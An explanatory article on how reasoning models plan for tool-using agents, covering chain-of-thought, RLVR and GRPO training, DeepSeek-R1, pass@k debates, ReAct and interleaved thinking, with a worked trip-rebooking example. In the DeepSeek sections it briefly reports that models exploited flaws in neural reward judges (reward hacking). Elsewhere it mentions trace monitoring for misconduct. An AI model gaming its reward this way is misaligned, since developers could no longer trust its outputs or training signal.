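# Reasoning models as planners for tool-using agents

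## Chat models, reasoning models, tools and agents

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it gives an answer. Developers now routinely connect such models to tools, which are software that searches the web, runs code, edits files or makes purchases. A model works as an agent when it calls tools in a loop and reads each result before it takes the next step. How well an agent does on a long task depends a good deal on planning, which means working out which steps the task needs and in what order. Planning also affects safety, because an agent that can plan a useful task over many steps can also plan a harmful one. However, the reasoning it writes may let people see a plan before the agent acts on it.

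### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The network takes in the text so far, its context, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end. Then the calculation runs again on the slightly longer text. The probability of a whole text x₁, …, xₙ is therefore a product with one factor per token:

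P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of a token given everything before it. The basic procedure never erases a token, so everything the model writes, including its mistakes, stays in the context and influences what follows. The model can correct a mistake only by writing more text.

Training on a large body of text produces a network that continues documents. Developers turn this network into a chat model by training it further on examples of good replies and on human judgements about which of two replies is better. A chat model answers directly, so the first token it writes is usually part of the reply. This is fine for a simple question, but in a five-step calculation the model starts its answer before it has written any of the steps.

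### From prompts to reasoning models

Researchers first got models to write out their steps by changing the prompt rather than the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models a few worked examples, each containing a question, intermediate steps and an answer. In one example, reprinted in the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Roger has five tennis balls and buys two more cans of three. An ordinary example would give only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought version first states that Roger started with five balls, that two cans of three make six, and that five and six make 11. With only eight such examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, set a record on GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems. It beat a version of GPT-3 that had been specially trained and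 used a verifier, a second model that checks answers. The ability to reason this way appeared only in sufficiently large models.

The worked examples soon turned out to be unnecessary. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that adding "Let's think step by step" to the request is often enough, a trick from a May 2022 paper.

Prompting of this sort relies on reasoning a model can already write. With o1, previewed on 12 September 2024, OpenAI trained the reasoning itself through reinforcement learning, a method that makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. The programmer Simon Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes the models as a specialised extension of the step-by-step prompt. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, the company's chat model of the time, on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American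 high-school students. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average (9.3% in the post's appendix), and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. When o1 made 64 attempts at each problem and the most common answer counted, its score rose to 83%.

In blind comparisons, human raters preferred o1-preview's answers by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some tasks that mostly involve writing. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning trace, the text the model writes while reasoning, and showed users a model-generated summary instead. Its reasons included competitive advantage and keeping the option to monitor the trace for signs of misconduct.

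In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 at a lower cost. DeepSeek published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, and described how it trained the model, so other groups could study R1 and build on it. Reasoning models spread quickly after that.

Reasoning models have since become harder to separate from chat models, because many developers now sell one model with an adjustable amount of reasoning. In September 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra without reasoning and GPT-6 Astra at low effort as separate entries in its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. For such a model, "chat model" and "reasoning model" are best understood as names for two ways of running it, one in which it starts answering immediately and one in which it reasons first.

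### Tools, harnesses and agents

A language model by itself only produces text, however long it reasons. In *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, a lecture from a course on training language models, Lambert gives two requests that such a model cannot fulfill. The first is to say who the president is today. The model's knowledge stops at the date of its training data, but a single search would supply the answer. The second is to move all the research papers from a downloads folder to another folder and add their dates to the file names. More knowledge would not help with this request, because the model can only describe moving the files.

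Tool calls close both gaps. The software around the model, its harness, first places a description of each available tool in the context: a name, a sentence on what the tool does, and the arguments it accepts. The model then generates text as usual until it writes a structured request such as this one:

```
{"name": "search_flights",
 "arguments": {"from": "Boston", "to": "Denver", "date": "2026-12-15"}}
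```

The harness recognises the request, runs the search and adds the list of flights to the context. The model then continues generating from there. It never connects to an airline itself. As Lambert writes, "The model's only power is emitting tokens". Ordinary software does the rest, so the harness can also refuse a call or hold it until a person approves.

Some tools do one narrow thing, like the flight search above. A code interpreter is the most general tool, because the model can write a program for each task. For example, to print π to 50 digits, the model can write and run a short program that computes them, instead of generating them from memory and perhaps getting some wrong.

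Running this cycle in a loop gives an agent. The loop fits in about ten lines of code. The harness sends the context to the model. If the reply contains tool calls, the harness runs them, appends the results to the context and sends it back. Otherwise, the loop ends and the reply goes to the user. A trajectory is the record of one complete run, with its reasoning, calls, results and final answer.

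Besides running this loop, a working harness cuts or summarises old material when the context fills up, limits which files and services the agent may access, and sometimes starts other agents on parts of the job. Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenHands are well-known harnesses for programming. The same model can behave very differently in different harnesses, so Lambert treats every agent benchmark score as a joint result of model and harness. A planning failure may also come from either, since a model cannot keep to a budget that the harness has cut from its context.

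Research on tool use and research on reasoning were separate for some time. ReAct, a method from October 2022, combined them by having a model alternate between reasoning and using tools. Commercial reasoning models followed on 16 April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, its first reasoning models that could use and combine every tool in ChatGPT, including web search, Python and image generation (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach them both how and when to use tools. In its example, a user asks how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's. The model can search for utility data, write code for a forecast, draw a graph and explain the result, and it can search again if the first results are inadequate. According to the system card, the safety document released with the models, they can call tools partway through a reasoning trace, for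 example to crop an image or run an analysis (OpenAI, 2025).

By late 2026 this combination is standard in leading models. The October revision of the Intelligence Index, a composite score from Artificial Analysis (2026), reflects this change by giving well over half its weight to coding tasks, scientific work in a terminal and office work. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (max) ranked first with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A day later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which scores slightly higher than Carbon and costs less per task. The best models with downloadable weights come from the Chinese developers of Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM, and in October the strongest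 of them trailed the leader by 12 points.

The models' ranking depends on the test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested the new models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it did poorly at software engineering. A high rank does not make a model dependable at work, either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. Reasoning also takes time and money. At its highest setting, Claude Fable 5.2 takes nearly four minutes to produce the first token of an answer, and an average task in the index takes it 44 minutes and costs about $27.

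### Plans, and a trip to rebook

A plan is a set of steps with an order, preconditions and a goal. The goal is what should be true at the end. A precondition is something that must be true before a step can work. Preconditions determine most of the order, because a step that needs a fact from another step has to come after it. Steps that do not depend on each other can run in any order or at the same time.

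A traveller might ask an agent to move a flight and a hotel stay to the following week, for at most $300 extra in total. The agent has six tools.

| Tool | What it does | Changes a booking? |
|---|---|---|
| get_booking | returns the current flight, hotel, dates, prices and change rules | No |
| search_flights | lists flights and fares for a given date | No |
| search_hotels | lists rooms and rates for given dates | No |
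| compare_prices | works out the extra cost of a new flight and room over the current ones | No |
| change_flight | gives up the current seat and books another | Yes |
| change_hotel | gives up the current room and books another | Yes |

A chat model that answers immediately, without tools, might begin, "You can usually change a flight on the airline's website. Changes a week ahead often cost $75 to $200, so $300 should cover both." This advice is plausible, but the model has not looked at the booking or changed the trip. A reasoning model in an agent loop might first write, "The $300 covers the flight and the hotel together, so I need both prices before I change either. The dates and the change rules are in the booking." It would then call get_booking as its first action.

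This comparison changes both the reasoning and the tools. A chat model with the same six tools could also start with get_booking, or it could go directly to change_flight, since the request asks for a changed flight. Reasoning gives the model a place to work out, before the first call, that the two prices depend on each other.

The flight and hotel changes depend on each other because the request names a week but not a day. Suppose that flying on Monday adds $90 to the fare and $240 to the hotel bill, because a conference has raised room rates. The total is $330, which is over the limit. Flying on Tuesday adds $160 to the fare and $110 to the hotel bill, for a total of $270, which is within the limit. An agent that chooses the cheapest flight first will discover only when it looks for a room that the trip is over budget. A sound plan calls get_booking first, then search_flights and search_hotels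 for several days, in either order, then compare_prices on the combinations. It calls change_flight and change_hotel only after it has found a pair of dates that fits the budget.

Making a plan and carrying it out are separate tasks. An agent with this plan could still pass the wrong date to change_flight, or lose track of the limit after pages of search results. The last affordable room could sell while the agent is comparing prices. An agent could also correctly book the Monday flight that a bad plan called for. A test that checks only the final bookings would count all these cases as failures, without showing whether the plan or its execution was at fault. Planning can also continue during execution, because an agent can revise the remaining steps whenever a result comes back.

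Mistakes in the first four steps are easy to fix. The agent can repeat a search or correct a comparison, and the traveller loses only a few seconds. The effects of the last two tools are hard to undo. After change_flight runs, someone else may take the old seat, and moving back can mean paying a second fee and whatever fare the airline then charges. A discounted hotel room may be non-refundable. The agent with the Monday ticket can exceed the budget, leave the traveller with a flight and a hotel in different weeks, or pay again to reverse the change if the old flight still has a seat. Even the careful plan carries some of this risk, because change_flight and change_hotel are separate calls and the room can become unavailable between them.

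## What reasoning before answering adds, and how it is trained

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. To produce one token, a transformer sends the context through the stack once, from bottom to top, which is called a pass. Each layer works on all the tokens at the same time, so a pass can do an enormous amount of calculation in parallel. However, a step that needs the result of another step has to happen in a higher layer, and the number of layers is fixed no matter how hard the question is.

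Suppose a ball lies under one of five cups, and a question lists 200 moves that each rearrange the cups. The ball's position after each move depends on its position before that move. A model that answers immediately has to work through all 200 moves in one pass through its layers. It could use fewer rounds by combining the moves in pairs, then the pairs in pairs, and so on, but the number of rounds would still grow with the number of moves. In each pass, a model that writes down the ball's position after every move only has to read the last position, apply one move and write the new position. The written token carries a result from the last layer back to the first, where the next pass can use it.

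### What the theory proves

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much reasoning before answering adds. They studied which problems a transformer can solve, for inputs of any length n, when it writes t(n) tokens before its answer.

Without intermediate tokens, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input is. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, this excludes the cup game and deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way connections. Adding a number of tokens proportional to the logarithm of the input length n hardly helps. With a number proportional to n, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed set of states.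 The cup game is a finite automaton with one state for each cup. With a polynomial number of tokens, such as n² or n³, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Behind these cases is a general pair of bounds:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems a transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens. The left-hand bound means that t(n) tokens are enough to simulate t(n) steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The right-hand bound means that a transformer writing t(n) tokens can solve only problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to t(n) + log n. The route problem is close to planning, since a plan is a route of actions from the current state to the goal. A transformer can solve the route problem with a number of tokens proportional to n².

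These theorems describe what some setting of the weights could compute, but training may never find that setting. The constructions also use an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. The limits concern inputs of unlimited length, so a deep network may still solve a short cup game in one pass. Later work has not changed the main contrast. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, while an unlimited chain of thought lets them simulate any Turing machine. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a similar result by Li and colleagues for transformers with limited numerical precision.

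### Learning from answers that a program can check

Extra tokens help only if the model puts useful steps in them. Developers train models to do this mainly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which requires questions and a program that can check the answers, but no examples of good reasoning.

1. The model writes several complete attempts at the same question. The attempts differ because sampling is random.
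2. The checker gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training program compares each reward with the others in the group.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the better attempts become more probable and the worse ones less probable.

DeepSeek trained R1 with a version called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1*. The comparison in step 3 gives each attempt i an advantage Aᵢ, computed from the rewards r₁ to r_G of the G attempts in its group:

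Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around their mean. Suppose the model makes four attempts and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The standard deviation is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4), or about 0.433. The advantage of the correct attempt is 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and that of each wrong attempt is −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

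More generally, if a share p of the attempts is correct, each correct attempt gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). Rare successes therefore have a large effect. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question, so a single success gets about +3.87 and each failure gets about −0.26. If all the attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the questions just beyond a model's reach, from which it has most to learn, give it no signal.

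In step 4, the program multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the attempt's new probability to its old one, and changes the model's weights to raise the average of the results. To keep the changes small, it stops rewarding an increase in probability once the ratio passes a set limit, and subtracts a penalty when the model drifts from a reference copy. An older method, PPO, also trains a second network of similar size to predict the final reward from an unfinished attempt. This is difficult for long reasoning, because the model may later contradict what it wrote first. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the baseline instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

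The advantage applies to an attempt as a whole, so training makes the useless steps in a successful attempt more probable along with the useful ones. A lucky guess also gets the same reward as a sound derivation, but nobody has to specify what good reasoning looks like.

### What happened in DeepSeek's training

DeepSeek first tried the method in almost pure form on a model called R1-Zero. Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned only to continue text, and skipped the usual step of training on example replies. DeepSeek prompted the model to reason before answering. A program checked mathematical answers against a reference and ran code against tests, and the model earned a further reward for keeping to the format. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit the flaws of such judges in long training runs, a problem known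 as reward hacking.

Over 10,400 training steps, average accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five levels of MATH, another set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The replies also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not favour length. The model increasingly went back over its steps, verified results and tried other methods, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. In one example, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait" partway through an equation with nested square roots and started the derivation again.

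This backtracking may be less spontaneous than it looks. The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped, so some of the late change may reflect the higher limit. DeepSeek had also trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on a great deal of mathematics and code, and on web pages containing answers generated by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues write that this exposure enabled the model to generate plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

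R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and scored only 46.6% on IF-Eval, a test of following formatting instructions. DeepSeek began training R1 on several thousand examples of readable reasoning, which improved the format but temporarily lowered the AIME score to 59.0%. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning, followed by training on about 800,000 selected examples, roughly a quarter of which did not involve reasoning. A second round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpful and harmless replies. The finished model scored 79.8% on AIME and 83.3% on IF-Eval.

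The last round resembles ordinary chat-model tuning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to cover R1, explains that this round comes last because preference-based rewards work only once the model's reasoning is solid. Even then, DeepSeek used them for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led to reward hacking. The table compares ordinary chat tuning with the training of R1-Zero.

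| | Chat tuning | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | Imitation of example replies | None |
| Source of the reward | A network trained on human preferences | A program that checks answers and runs tests |
| What earns a reward | A reply that people would probably prefer | A correct answer in the required format |
| Reasoning | Follows the examples, which often omit checking and second thoughts | Free in content, up to a maximum length |
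| Suitable tasks | Almost any request, including writing | Tasks with a checkable answer |
| Typical problem | Replies that please the reward network without being better | Reasoning that is hard to read |

R1 could not use search engines, calculators or other tools, but the same kind of reward can apply to whole sequences of tool calls.

### New ability or more reliable ability

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose fivefold. The model may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may now regularly solve problems it used to solve occasionally. In the second case, pretraining sets a limit on what the model can solve, and reinforcement learning only brings the model closer to it.

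Researchers try to tell the two apart with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 1%, this chance is about 92% at k = 256. Measuring pass@k at a large k therefore helps show which problems the model can solve but rarely does.

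Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to compare base models with the same models after RLVR, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128.

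Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable word problems in GSM8K. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, 24 of them with at least one sound derivation. The trained models' solutions were also ones the base model was quite likely to write. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes good solutions more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, did raise the whole curve.

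The decline at large k is now well established, but its meaning is disputed. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that standard training would lower pass@256 even if the model were learning something new. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically 100%. More training on that problem cannot raise the figure. It can only concentrate probability on a few solutions, and rarer ones disappear. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training problems), while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

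The total also hides gains and losses. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, while a larger number stopped being solvable. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems without a single success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. Under GRPO, a group of attempts that all fail has zero advantages, but they gave each wrong attempt a reward of −1 and did not subtract the group's mean, so the model still learned to avoid the failures it had sampled. In their view, most of the training effort in the usual recipe goes to problems the model can already solve.

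Part of the disagreement is about what "cannot solve" means. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a formal result that training with this family of algorithms makes no progress if the base model never generates a correct answer. In practice, a language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, so the limit depends on how many attempts the available compute allows.

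Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) build on this in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* If a task takes five steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it completes the whole chain 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24% of the time. If training raises each step to 70%, it completes the chain 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% of the time. They trained models only on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the tasks that the original models failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became solvable in at least one attempt in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%.

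Wang and colleagues call this a new ability. It might not count as one by Yue and colleagues' stricter standard, since a model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt would almost certainly succeed at least once in 2,000 attempts. The practical difference is still large for planning, because a plan is a chain of steps and few users would pay for 2,000 attempts at it.

The training data also affect the outcome. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025; a different Yue) controlled all of their models' training data. They first trained small models, with 100 million parameters, on artificial arithmetic problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning did not improve pass@128 on problems of this length, whatever data they used for it. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which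 the models could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Training on much harder problems did not work as well. The models also needed to have seen a type of story problem in about 1% of their earlier training data before reinforcement learning could extend their skill to it.

This accounts for much of the conflict. Yue and colleagues tested mainly on mathematics and code, which base models have already been trained on extensively, so there was little room for new ability to appear. Training length may matter too. ProRL, a 2025 experiment that trained a small model for much longer than usual, found gains on some tasks where the base model had failed every attempt.

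A small amount of outside help can also extend the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues gave models a teacher's written solutions to 20 problems near or beyond the limit of their ability, then trained them with ordinary GRPO, and ran this cycle three times. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. This fits the earlier finding on distillation, but it is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning alone can extend that range, because the teacher supplied the new ideas.

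Studies of the networks' internals have not settled how training changes them. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features, patterns of activity linked to reasoning, whose scores were indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines how models represent errors in arithmetic and finds that training changed the output probabilities but not those representations. Both findings can be right, since training may build some features and leave others unchanged.

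There is less evidence for tool-using agents. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) test whether the results from mathematics carry over. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model a search tool and 100 questions that each required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt, the base model solved 77 questions and the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 81. A third version, trained to imitate expert examples of the same training problems, solved 73.

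The gain from 77 to 81 is too small to establish a real expansion of ability, although Zhai and colleagues interpret it that way. After training, the model solved five questions it had previously missed and missed one it had previously solved. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. On mathematics problems, for which neither model had a tool, training produced three gains and three losses. The evidence for an advantage over imitation is stronger, because the reinforcement-learning version solved nine questions that the imitation-trained version missed, while the reverse happened only once.

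Present evidence suggests that RLVR mostly makes existing ability more reliable. It can add new ability when the training problems are slightly harder than those the model can usually solve, and does so more often when the original training left room for improvement. The models in these comparisons have at most 32 billion parameters, so the balance between these two effects could differ in the largest commercial systems.

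How much this matters to an agent depends on whether it can try again. A programming agent with a good set of tests can write 50 versions of a function and keep one that passes, so it benefits from rare solutions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that a model that loses them becomes less useful for this kind of search even as its pass@1 improves. The agent that rebooks a trip can repeat its searches freely, but not its call to change_flight.

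## How reasoning and tool calls alternate

An agent learns what a hotel room costs only when the harness puts the search result in its context, and the price may disrupt its plan. A reasoning model can adjust by reasoning again after each result, before it makes the next call. Most current agents work this way.

### One cycle of the loop

A single cycle has six steps.

1. The harness sends the model the context: general instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's request and a record of earlier calls and results.
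2. The model writes some reasoning about what the latest result means and what is still missing.
3. The model writes a structured call with the tool's name and arguments, then stops generating.
4. The harness reads the call and runs the tool.
5. The harness adds the result to the context, with a label that matches it to the call.
6. The harness sends the longer context back, and the model reasons about the new result.

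The model does nothing while the tool runs. It keeps no memory of its own between requests, so anything it needs in the next cycle has to be in the context it receives.

In step 3 the model can also write several calls at once. In *Extended thinking with tool use* (Albert, 2025), a notebook since updated for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a user is organising an outdoor technology meetup in London for the next evening and wants to know whether to move indoors and what to open the talk with. The model reasons that the weather and the news are unrelated, so it requests both together. The weather tool returns 62°F and cloudy. In its next round of reasoning, the model notes that this is a current reading, not a forecast for tomorrow, and its answer tells the organiser to check an hourly forecast in the morning. The model could have foreseen this gap from the tool's description, which mentioned only "current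 weather information", but it raised the problem only after it saw the result.

### The trip, cycle by cycle

The agent has a harder problem with the traveller who wants to move a flight and a hotel stay to the following week for at most $300 extra. Suppose the first four cycles go like this.

| Cycle | Reasoning (shortened) | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The $300 covers the flight and the hotel together. I need the current prices and the change rules. | get_booking | Boston to Denver on Monday 7 December, $210; three hotel nights, $420; both can be changed |
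| 2 | The new trip could start on Monday or Tuesday. I'll check both fares. | search_flights for 14 and for 15 December | Monday $300, Tuesday $370 |
| 3 | Monday's fare is only $90 more, which leaves $210 for the room. I'll look for a room from Monday. | search_hotels, 14 to 17 December | Cheapest room $660, because of a conference |
| 4 | That room is $240 more, so Monday comes to $330 and is over the limit. Tuesday's fare is $160 more, which leaves $140 for the room. | search_hotels, 15 to 18 December | Cheapest room $530 |

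The Tuesday room costs $110 more than the current one, so the total is $270. The agent can confirm this with compare_prices and then make the two changes.

The agent changes its plan in cycle 3 because of the hotel result. Until then it was going to choose the Monday flight, and nothing in the flight prices indicated a problem. A more careful agent would have searched for rooms on both days at once, as a plan written in advance might have required, but this agent recovers because it reasons about the result before it acts. If it had called change_flight straight after the hotel search, it would have bought the Monday ticket.

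In cycle 4, the agent concludes that Monday is too expensive and that it has $140 left for a Tuesday room. Both conclusions appear only in its reasoning, not in any tool result, so the agent has to work them out again if the harness removes that reasoning.

### ReAct and its critics

Prompting was enough to produce this alternation in 2022. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave Google's PaLM one to six examples of tasks people had solved, with their thoughts written between their actions. PaLM then followed the same pattern on new tasks.

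"ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" describes its method as expanding the agent's choices. An ordinary agent picks each action from a set A of actions that its environment accepts, such as "open drawer 1". A ReAct agent picks from A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible pieces of text. A piece of text from L, called a thought, changes nothing outside the model and gets no result back. It only extends the context from cₜ to (cₜ, thought), and the model chooses its next action using this longer context.

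The gains were largest on tasks with many steps. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, such as finding a sheet of paper and examining it under a desk lamp, and some games take more than 50 steps. ReAct completed 71% of 134 new games with the best of six prompts, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. On WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million products, thoughts raised the success rate from 30.1% to 40.0%, while human experts reached 59.6%. Yao and colleagues saw that the model without thoughts failed to break goals into smaller ones or lost track of the state of the game. When thoughts only restated the situation and the remaining goal, the best ALFWorld score was 53%, so much of the benefit seemed to come from working out what to do next.

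On questions that need facts from Wikipedia, the results were mixed.

| Method | HotpotQA (questions needing several articles) | Fever (checking claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning without tools | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Tools without reasoning | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |

Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA trajectories to find out why ReAct and reasoning without tools failed. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures of reasoning without tools and none of ReAct's. However, 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, compared with 16% for reasoning without tools. One common error was getting stuck in a loop of repeated thoughts and actions. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed a search that returned nothing useful. The best HotpotQA score, 35.1%, came from combining the two methods. When ReAct had no answer after seven steps, the system used the most common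 answer from 21 attempts without tools.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for these gains. In its experiments, ReAct's performance on tasks like ALFWorld came mainly from the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problems, not from the alternation or the content of the thoughts. Small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could lower performance.

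This criticism weakens ReAct as evidence that alternation itself helps. It applies less directly to models trained to alternate, since they don't need examples to copy. Yao and colleagues found an early sign that training matters. On HotpotQA, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters did worse with ReAct prompts than with any of the three other methods tested. Once the models were trained on 3,000 successful trajectories, ReAct became the best of the four methods, and the trained 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompted version of the 62-billion-parameter model.

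### Models trained to reason between calls

Not all reasoning models alternated between reasoning and tool calls at first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, reasoned before requesting tools but, according to Anthropic at the time, did not reason again after getting the results until the user's next message. In April, OpenAI's o3 could call tools partway through its reasoning. In May, Claude Sonnet 4 began to reason between calls, a technique MacStories credits Anthropic with pioneering. Developers call it interleaved thinking, especially when the earlier reasoning stays available during the task.

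Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* compares the two patterns on a small task in which a user asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and how it compares with the monthly average. Without interleaved thinking, the model reasons once, calls a calculator, queries a database and answers. With it, the model also reasons after the calculator returns $7,500 and again after the database returns an average of $5,200. Both patterns give the same answer, 44% above average, because neither result was a surprise. Models can make a series of calls without interleaved thinking, and the extra reasoning matters mainly when a result doesn't fit the plan, as with the $660 room.

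Models with downloadable weights followed in late 2025. vLLM's *Interleaved Thinking*, a guide to software for running such models, lists Kimi K2 Thinking and MiniMax-M2 as supporting the method and warns that it uses more tokens and slows responses.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains how DeepSeek got a model to combine reasoning with tool use. The company had examples of reasoning without tools and of tool use without reasoning, so it wrote instructions that told the model to make tool calls inside its reasoning. The model succeeded only occasionally, but that was enough to start reinforcement learning.

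Interleaved thinking, or reasoning between tool calls, is now a standard feature of the leading models. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 adjust how often and how deeply they reason to suit each request, and users cannot switch the reasoning off. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a task record that lists thought steps and tool calls in chronological order.

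### What happens to earlier reasoning

The harness resends the whole history every cycle, so the system needs a rule for what to do with earlier reasoning. With DeepSeek-R1, the software removed the old reasoning when the next message arrived and kept the answer. This works for chat because the answer usually contains what the user needs later. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) explains that the company trained o3 and o4-mini to work without reasoning from earlier turns of an ordinary conversation.

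With tools, however, the next message is usually a tool result that arrives mid-task. DeepSeek found that removing the reasoning then made the model reason through the whole problem again for each call. In the rebooking example, the agent would begin cycle 4 with the request, the booking and three prices, but without the conclusions it had drawn from them. It would have to work out again that the limit covers both purchases, what each option adds and why it was looking at Monday. Since sampling is random, it might also settle on a different plan halfway through.

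*DeepSeek-V3.2* therefore keeps the earlier reasoning when tool results arrive and removes it only when the user sends a new message. Even then, the tool calls and their results stay. If the traveller saw the Tuesday proposal and asked about Wednesday, the agent would still have all the prices, but it would need to work out again why it had rejected Monday.

This rule works only if the harness labels messages correctly. Roo Code and Terminus, two coding harnesses, deliver tool results as user messages, so every result triggers the removal. DeepSeek recommends running the model without reasoning in such harnesses.

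Some newer models keep their reasoning from one user turn to the next. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the GPT-5.6 models use reasoning from earlier user turns by default, whereas older models use only reasoning from the current turn. Lambert notes that Kimi K3 also keeps its reasoning when the user sends a new message.

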